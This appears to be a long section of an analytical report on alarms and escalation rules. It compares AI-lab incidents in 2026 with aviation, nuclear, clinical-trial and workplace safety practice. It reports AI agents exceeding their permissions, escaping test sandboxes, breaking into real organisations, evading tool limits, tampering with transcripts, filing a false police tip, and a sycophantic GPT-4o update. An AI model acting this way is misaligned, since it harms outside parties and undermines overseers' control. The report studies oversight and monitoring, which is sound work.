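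The comparison is loose, because Shlegeris had in mind a model that was secretly working against its developers, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Staff could more easily treat that as a technical problem and carry on. The timing still supports the more pessimistic half of his argument. OpenAI slowed down only after the agents had harmed another company and the public had found out, even though its staff had caught agents escaping earlier.

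## What happens to other warnings that AI systems raise?

In June 2026, responders looked into an alarm during an OpenAI test and let the test continue because they decided the alarm was not serious enough to stop it. OpenAI staff had made similar decisions at least twice before, about a flattering chatbot and about a violent user. At Anthropic, by contrast, several of the incidents that came to light in 2026 had set off no alarm.

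### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Before a release, experienced staff talk to the new model in what they informally call a "vibe check". Some reported that this model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The formal evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' reports, decided against it, and later described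 that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI heard this alarm and overrode it. Much like the staff at the receiving station who doubted Gilbert Norman's first transmission after his arrest, the testers knew from experience that something had changed but could not say what.

The user trial was a poor way to judge whether the testers were right, because a sycophantic model should do well in it. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as one of the reward signals in training, and its user trials look at the same ratings, so a good result was likely either way. London had made a similar mistake when it took the continuing messages from Norman's radio set as a sign that he was free. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

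The decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and testers may have felt uneasy about some that turned out fine. The company does not report how often testers raised doubts or how often they were right, so outsiders can't tell how seriously to take a vague complaint. But holding the update back would have done little harm, because users could have kept using the old version.

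OpenAI took the next warning seriously. Staff watched how people used the new model over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. OpenAI also promised to block future releases based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

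### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The previous June, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but did not tell the police.

Most of what outsiders know about that decision comes from the Wall Street Journal. Other outlets repeat its reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, an automated review system flagged the posts and passed them to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The Decoder and The Standard report that the company's leaders decided against it, and The Standard adds that some employees had urged them to report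 the user. But Fortune's 2026 article on a later apology by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, implies that the dozen employees made the decision themselves.

It matters which version is right, because leaders who overruled worried staff may have been protecting the company, whereas a group that discussed the case and decided to wait may have misjudged unclear evidence. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the authorities. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a news item on a Maryland state website, reports that the Canadian police confirmed hearing from OpenAI after the attack.

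In this case the software was monitoring a person rather than an AI system. It raised the alarm months before the attack, and people read the warning and took it seriously enough to argue about it. But they only banned the account, which stopped the attacker from using it but did nothing about any danger outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", because it believed that reporting more people could itself cause harm. That concern is reasonable, since probably very few users flagged for violent posts go on to attack someone. If the proportion were one in 10,000, to use an invented figure, the police would question thousands of people who had only been writing fiction or venting for each attacker they found. Reporting every flagged user would then be worthwhile only if missing an attack were about 10,000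 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless person.

The word "imminent" causes a different problem. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account. Even if the reviewers had known that the user would attack the following February, the rule might not have required them to call the police, because the attack was still months away.

OpenAI soon changed its policy. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026), the company said the new rules would have sent the messages to the police. But it is easy to write a rule that catches a known case. The new policy also has to avoid reporting too many harmless users, and nobody can say whether a report in June would have prevented the attack.

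### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of these pages was a police request for information about the murder, and Claude filled in the form as if it had seen someone matching the description near the scene.

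Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives the fullest timeline. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not sending forms. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, while reviewing old transcripts. It told the police on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. The police had not noticed the tip either, because the notification email had gone to a spam folder.

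Nobody ignored a warning during those 72 days, because there was none, but Anthropic knew about the tip for the last nine days. According to the police, the company ended the test on the day it found out. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. But it could not see the police department's records, so it could not know on 28 September whether detectives were already following a false lead. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

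The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's agents did.

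Novaknown also relays press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted twenty incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, nineteen of them in August. If so, they submitted most of them after the false tip and before anyone had found the tip. An alarm in July could have prompted Anthropic to look at its other tests on live websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

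### Four break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic also missed more serious incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, a break-in from January. The first search, which relied on an AI agent, had overlooked the transcripts that showed it. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. In all four tests, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

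Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so human overseers would have depended on an AI model to choose which ones they saw. That model was Claude, which may overlook some kinds of behaviour in its own transcripts.

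The wartime parallel here is John Macalister's radio, not Lauwers's, because every message the Germans sent on Macalister's had correct security checks. Firmer rules on responding to alarms would not have exposed the Germans' use of his radio or Claude's January break-in.

### How often do people refuse a coding agent?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many people approve by reflex. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

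A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The software sends permission requests for harmless commands too, so a request is not an alarm. If 97% of commands are harmless, users should approve about that many. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't agree to everything. But someone may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

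An experiment in the August post gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks with Claude. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks actions automatically. The published figures give these results:

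| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in the session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were also little use as a backup, catching six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

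The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also about to make the classifier the default and had an interest in a good result. Even so, the gap is too large for these reasons to explain fully.

The experiment measured whether people notice danger in a stream of routine requests, the same problem an F Section officer faced with a pile of teleprints. It did not measure how people respond when a monitor flags a particular command as dangerous. To measure that, the vendor would have had to show some testers the classifier's verdict and count how many overrode it.

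Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### The classifier's own excuses

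The classifier makes mistakes too. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five blocks in six are false alarms. A person reviewing every block might soon start approving the blocked actions without checking them.

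Anthropic avoids this by sending each refusal to Claude instead of asking a person about it. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually results in one extra attempt. The software brings in the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a risky action, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" some work without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. This looks much like the habit of finding an innocent explanation for a missing security check. Replacing a tired person with software solves the problem of fatigue, but the software can still wrongly dismiss an alarm.

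### What doctors and nurses do with AI alerts

Hospitals have used automated predictions for longer, and researchers have measured how staff respond to them. Many of the studies concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the usual setting, it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had it. The study measured the model's accuracy, not the staff's response, but it shows that staff would not have been foolish to ignore such alerts. A quick look at the patient is still worthwhile if missing sepsis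 is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary check.

Clinicians responded better to a better warning system. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning system that monitored 590,736 patients for sepsis at five American hospitals. In a companion paper, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis. They checked nearly all the alerts before making up their minds, whereas the students in the cockpit-alarm experiment by Bliss and colleagues had mostly answered alarms only as often as the alarms were true. Checking nearly every alert works well when each check takes little effort.

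Adams and colleagues found that the death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. But the researchers did not randomly assign which alerts got a quick response, so clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to diagnose and treat.

Later randomised trials dealt with that problem. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) randomised 39 doctors and their 15,965 patients to test an AI model that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within ninety days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Arabi and colleagues (2025) introduced electronic sepsis alerts in a random order across 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, and found that the risk of dying in hospital within ninety days fell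 by about 15%. Those alerts used a simple clinical score rather than AI. The trials show that enough staff acted on the alerts to save lives, but not how many alerts staff ignored.

### A car that waited before braking

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its report in 2019.

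The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternated between a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her movements. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that there was an emergency. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second at that point because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the human operator to step in if the danger was real.

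The operator had been looking at a phone. The car sounded no warning until the one-second delay ended, about a fifth of a second before it hit Herzberg. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of operators. Uber later removed the delay.

The engineers had decided months earlier to discount every alarm, so nobody in the car made that decision. A delay to rule out false alarms can be sensible if something else protects people in the meantime. Uber relied on the operator for that protection but did not tell the operator that the delay had begun.

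### Warnings that people acted on

Anthropic describes three cases in which its classifier stopped Claude from doing damage inside the company. In the first, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get full administrative control.

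The company also responded to the break-ins it had initially missed. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it paused some training, most of which had resumed by September, while some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

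Companies also act on warnings about their users. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat report on people who had misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The Associated Press (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified, which does not cover any misuse it failed to identify.

Cases where people acted on a warning are harder to find than failures, because an attack that never happens doesn't make the news. If staff at AI companies received 1,000 true warnings, acted on 950, and half of the other 50 ended in public harm, newspapers would report 25 disasters that followed ignored warnings. A reader could easily conclude that companies always ignore warnings, even though these companies acted on 95% of them.

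Companies' own reports are biased the other way, because a firm that sells a safety feature tends to describe the occasions when it worked. The hospital studies and the experiment with 1,053 testers largely avoid both problems, because the researchers counted every alert or every planted command, whatever happened next. But those studies covered small decisions that someone could make in seconds. Telling the police about a user or stopping a large test is harder and much rarer. To find out whether the decision of 27 June was typical, an investigator would need a list of every serious alert that OpenAI's staff received that year, including the ones that led to nothing, and a record of what they did about each.

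## Which rules make people act on alarms in other dangerous work?

N Section's officers in 1942 and OpenAI's responders in June 2026 could decide for themselves whether an alarm justified stopping. Other industries have taken part of that decision away from people who have a reason to carry on. Airline pilots must obey a collision warning even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically, outside experts can recommend ending a drug trial, and many companies let any worker halt an unsafe job. Some of these rules work much better than others, and pilots break the collision-warning rule, the strictest of them, surprisingly often.

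### A collision warning that outranks the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane bound for Brussels were converging at the same height over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on board both aircraft, issued instructions for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

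The Boeing's pilot descended. In the Tupolev, according to the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the copilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb", and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, objected again, but nobody acted on it. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

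The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. He was working at two desks because his managers had for years let the second night controller rest. His telephone lines were also down, so a controller in Karlsruhe, who had received an automatic alert two minutes before the collision, could not warn him.

The Tupolev's crew had contradictory rules. Their airline prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but its manual also said air traffic control had the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU investigators think the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

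Two airliners had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency, describes how the agency strengthened its procedures in response to both accidents. Under the text ICAO adopted, pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even against a controller's order, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way. They may disobey only if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and a stall or ground-proximity warning takes precedence. Pilots might also disregard an alarm because they think they can see the other aircraft, so ICAO warned them that the aircraft they see may not be the one that set it off.

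TCAS coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A pilot who disobeys can therefore spoil the other crew's escape as well as his own. The Zurich controller's order might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but its pilot was correctly obeying TCAS. A fixed rule helps here partly because it lets each crew rely on what the other will do.

### How often pilots obey

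The Swiss aviation regulator's page *Resolution advisories* (FOCA, 2025) shows that the rule is still in force. Pilots often don't follow it properly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 instructions, using a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Pilots flew between 38% and 55% of them correctly, depending on the method and timing. For instructions to climb or descend, the figure was at most 33%.

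The lowest overall figure understates compliance. It comes from checking the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds, but pilots are allowed five seconds to react and then need about three more to reach the required speed from level flight. Under a second method, which allowed for what pilots could have achieved in that time, 55% of responses were correct after eight seconds, and in another 31% of cases the aircraft was moving the right way but too slowly. So in about 86% of cases, pilots had at least begun to do what TCAS required.

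Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why the other pilots did not comply. Needless alarms cannot be the main explanation. Most of the instructions were to level off, which TCAS typically tells pilots to do when their aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another is flying at the next level. A pilot about to level off anyway might well see no danger, but pilots obeyed these instructions more often than instructions to climb or descend. Compliance was also poor at high altitude, so the main explanation cannot be that pilots trust their eyes when flying low and slowly.

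Lack of practice is a more promising explanation. The Tupolev's crew had taken TCAS courses but could not practise in a simulator, because those for their aircraft lacked the equipment. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a European study, reports that training covered some of the rarer and more demanding instructions only about 30% of the time. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which pilots complied fully in 68% of runs and a training programme helped.

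Manufacturers have also tried to make the rule easier to follow. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of TCAS instructions in crowded airspace and another that helps the crew fly them. Airlines can now compare their pilots' responses with those of other airlines, according to the *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The report counts three mid-air collisions between 2016 and 2025, but this low number is weak evidence of how well pilots obey TCAS, because controllers resolve most conflicts before TCAS has to.

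The rule sometimes forces an airliner to abandon a landing. FOCA gives the example of a crew that had to break off an approach and climb because a small aircraft was doing aerobatics below. Another drawback is that pilots must sometimes act against their own judgement when it is right.

### Reactors that do not wait for an operator

A nuclear reactor's protection system starts the response to a dangerous condition without needing the operator's agreement. When sensors detect a problem such as too little water around the core, the system rapidly inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction.

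The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a design in which any one sensor can trip its own channel, but the reactor shuts down only when two channels have tripped. Suppose each of two channels has two sensors, and each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real danger. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 1 in 2,500 and the chance of missing the danger is about 1 in 5,000. The percentages are invented, but they show how combining sensors can make both kinds of error rarer.

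A broken sensor in a reactor counts as a warning of danger. The reactor can keep running on the other channel while staff urgently repair the fault. SOE's security check followed the same principle, but SOE had no second channel and no duty to investigate.

This caution occasionally causes a needless shutdown, which NRC's *Issue 90*, a note by the American nuclear regulator, accepts as a consequence of the fail-safe design. The plant's owner loses electricity sales during a shutdown but has agreed to that loss in advance, so nobody has to argue for accepting it while the reactor is in trouble.

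Automatic systems can also fail. In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor at Salem, New Jersey, stayed closed on two occasions three days apart. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. After the first shutdown, staff did not realise that the automatic system had failed, and they restarted the reactor without fixing it. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to heavy wear caused by poor maintenance. The calculation above assumes independent failures, but poor maintenance can disable both breakers together.

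A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a shutdown does not always leave the reactor safe. Engineers once believed it did, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami cut off power for cooling. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the shutdown also worked, but operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically.

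### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

Some plants leave more of the decision to operators, who then have to find the alarm that matters. On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant hours earlier. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up until it overflowed into pipework that could not hold it.

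In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two and a half seconds. The control system had about 2,040 alarms, and its designers had given 87% of them high priority, so the priority label was little help to the operators in choosing which to answer.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, finds that operators responded less effectively because there were so many alarms. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Better alarms would have helped the operators understand the problem, but they also needed a firm rule for when to shut the unit down. IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary*, from the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends a documented response for each alarm and no more alarms than one operator can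 monitor. For the vessel that overflowed, it recommends a high-level alarm that promptly starts removing the liquid.

Two later standards made similar advice more precise. EEMUA 191, a 1999 guide from an association of industrial equipment users, recommends that each operator receive, on average, no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. A signal that requires no action belongs in a log or on a display. Engineers who follow the standard write down each alarm's cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the action required.

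Plants have found the limits hard to meet. A widely reproduced comparison by Matrikon, which sold alarm software, reported an average of six to nine alarms every ten minutes in oil, petrochemical and power plants. Matrikon had an interest in reporting high alarm rates, but rates in hospitals are no lower. In the San Francisco intensive-care units that Drew and colleagues studied, a nurse looking after two patients would have been well over the limit.

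Reviewing a plant's thousands of alarms takes months of skilled work, and there is always a risk of deleting one that would have mattered. Keeping every alarm carries a similar risk, because an operator who receives one every few seconds will miss some.

### Outside experts who can see the results

In a clinical trial, the researchers and the company paying for it usually hope that the treatment works. A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who review the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee is often the only group that can see how the treated and untreated patients are doing, as Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* points out. The researchers can't explain away bad interim results that they haven't seen.

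Repeated reviews create a statistical problem. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find one in 5% of trials. If the committee tests the growing data five times at that level, the chance of at least one wrong finding is about 14%. Statisticians therefore set stopping boundaries before the trial begins. In a common version, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the result of review *k* out of five must satisfy:

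z ≥ 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

Here z measures how far the difference between the groups exceeds what chance would typically produce. A single test requires a z of 1.96. This boundary requires 4.56 at the first review and 2.04 at the last, so the committee can stop early only if the difference is very large.

The Women's Health Initiative shows how a boundary works alongside judgement. This American trial gave 16,608 women either combined hormone therapy or a placebo, partly to test whether the hormones prevented heart disease. In 2000 and 2001 its monitoring board arranged for participants to be told about a rise in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but let the trial continue because the overall balance of benefits and harms was still uncertain. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, the board recommended stopping. The number of breast cancer cases had crossed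 its boundary, with about 38 a year per 10,000 women on hormones against 30 on placebo, and a combined index of benefits and harms also pointed to net harm. In July, the trial's organisers told the women to stop taking the pills.

Stopping a trial early for benefit can make the treatment look more effective than it is. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that were not. If the completed trials showed a 20% cut in risk, the stopped ones would typically have shown a cut of about 43%. Early results swing up and down by chance, and a trial is most likely to cross the boundary for stopping during an upward swing. Some statisticians replied that the comparison overstates the problem, because removing the trials with the largest early effects makes the treatment look less effective in the remaining ones. Either way, an early stop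 leaves less data on side effects and long-term results.

The committee can only recommend, so the system depends on sponsors accepting its advice. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) notes that the sponsor convenes the committee. American regulations require one only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA's latest draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is not binding. Committees' advice is usually confidential while a trial is running, so it is hard to tell how often sponsors reject it. A sponsor that rejects the advice does at least have to overrule people whose careers don't depend on the drug.

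### Letting any worker stop the job

At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a problem can pull a cord beside the production line. Pulling it calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader has not solved the problem before the car reaches a marked point. Most pulls therefore take only a few moments of the leader's time, and the worker does not need to be sure that something is wrong.

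Workers use the cord often where they trust it. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs about twice a week. Differences in plant size and in how often things went wrong are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap. The BBC attributed it to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

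Many oil, construction and utility companies have a broader rule called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. The evidence, much of it anecdotal, suggests that workers often don't use it. SPE's *Reinforcing Stop-Work Authority the Right Way*, a column for petroleum engineers, says many front-line workers are too reluctant to stop a job, however often managers tell them they may. SHRM's *Stopping Unsafe Work*, an article for personnel managers, lists reasons workers don't speak up, such as being new to the crew, feeling intimidated and hearing colleagues say they have always done the job this way. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation.

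Employers usually respond with assertiveness training and written policies, as Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) note in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*. Their title suggests another difficulty: a worker may be thinking about how to do a job safely and never see a choice between stopping and carrying on. A crew that changes its method because of a worker's concern may have used stop-work authority well without recording a stop. Counting stops would miss these changes, as well as the unsafe jobs that nobody questioned.

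Stopping a job delays work and can annoy everyone else on site. Under stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job they think is unsafe, much of that annoyance falls on the worker who called the stop. Promising not to punish workers for stopping a job helps only if they believe the promise. When a reactor shuts down automatically, the operator cannot be blamed for it.

### What these rules depend on

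The better rules set out in advance what to do when an alarm sounds, and they don't require anyone to prove first that the danger is real. They also keep the time and effort needed for the first response fairly low. A pilot changes height for less than a minute, and a Toyota team leader walks over to look. People can therefore respond to a doubtful alarm without having to accept that a disaster is happening.

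They also need conditions that other kinds of work may lack:

| Rule | Safe action | What the alarm relies on | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Climb, descend or level off as instructed | A working transponder on the other aircraft | Simulator training, patchy for rare instructions |
| Reactor shutdown | Stop the chain reaction and keep cooling the core | Several sensors | Regular tests of the equipment |
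| Trial monitoring | Stop the treatment | Counts of illness and death in comparable groups | Scheduled reviews |
| Stop-work authority | Make the job safe, then wait | A worker's judgement | Daily on some production lines, rare elsewhere |

SOE had a fairly safe option, holding back the next agent, but its alarm was much less reliable than a bank of sensors. It also faced an enemy trying to defeat the alarm. Josef Goetz learned which check London wanted and put it in the next message, whereas a faulty valve can't adapt to what its operators expect. A rule that requires a fixed response to a fixed signal works worse against someone who can find out what the signal is.

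People trust alarms that are rarely false, but when alarms of any kind are rare, people get little practice in responding to them. The European radar recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial TCAS instructions, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years and would have five seconds to begin following it.

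## How could escalation rules for AI monitors be written?

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call responders received a true alarm, and as far as OpenAI has said, no rule required them to stop the test. OpenAI has since written such a rule. The new laws on advanced AI mostly cover what a company must report after something has gone wrong, and they let the company decide how to respond to an internal alarm.

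### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Under a new procedure OpenAI announced in August 2026, it aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor that reads models' written reasoning flags something. The most severe alerts, such as a model breaking through a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

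OpenAI's rule reverses SOE's burden of proof, because an unresolved doubt is enough to stop a run. SOE's N Section kept sending agents until somebody could prove that the Germans held its radios.

The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the June test, because the responders had established that the alert was true. But they would have had to class it as one of the most severe. The alert also came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the rule only for its reasoning monitors. Someone could also have called the alert a false positive because agents in a hacking test are bound to scan networks.

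An hour from detection to pause would have been fast enough in July, since the agents needed about half a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

Much of the plan was unfinished in August. OpenAI was building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and tools to halt every run of a given type at once. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. It is also extending its existing incident plan to cover misbehaving models, with a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, so it would have required staff to escalate the message board in May.

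The expanded plan is meant to specify who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it, but OpenAI has not said publicly who these people will be. The security advisers at IANS think OpenAI's account also leaves open what standards the rest of the industry should adopt.

### Anthropic's safety officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models and receives reports of policy violations. Staff can report anonymously, and at least one executive who does not answer to the officer can take their reports instead. Staff can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

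Leo Marks could have used such a route when his superiors told him to keep quiet. But Anthropic's route is for reporting breaches of its policy, and a monitor's alert can be true and urgent even if nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic promises to investigate reported breaches "promptly" and to tell its board promptly about any serious one. The policy's governance section doesn't set a deadline for acting on a monitor's alert or specify who decides how to respond.

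Anthropic may have escalation rules that it hasn't published. It promised "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its newer classifier for escape attempts ends the task automatically, much like a default pause.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

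The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

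The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. It caused no known injuries, and OpenAI could argue that the agents' tampering with their transcripts was too minor to count as the required kind of deception. The message board in May and June almost certainly would not have qualified. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI announced its part in the break-in one day after discovering it. The important delay was earlier, between the first internal warning and the decision to stop.

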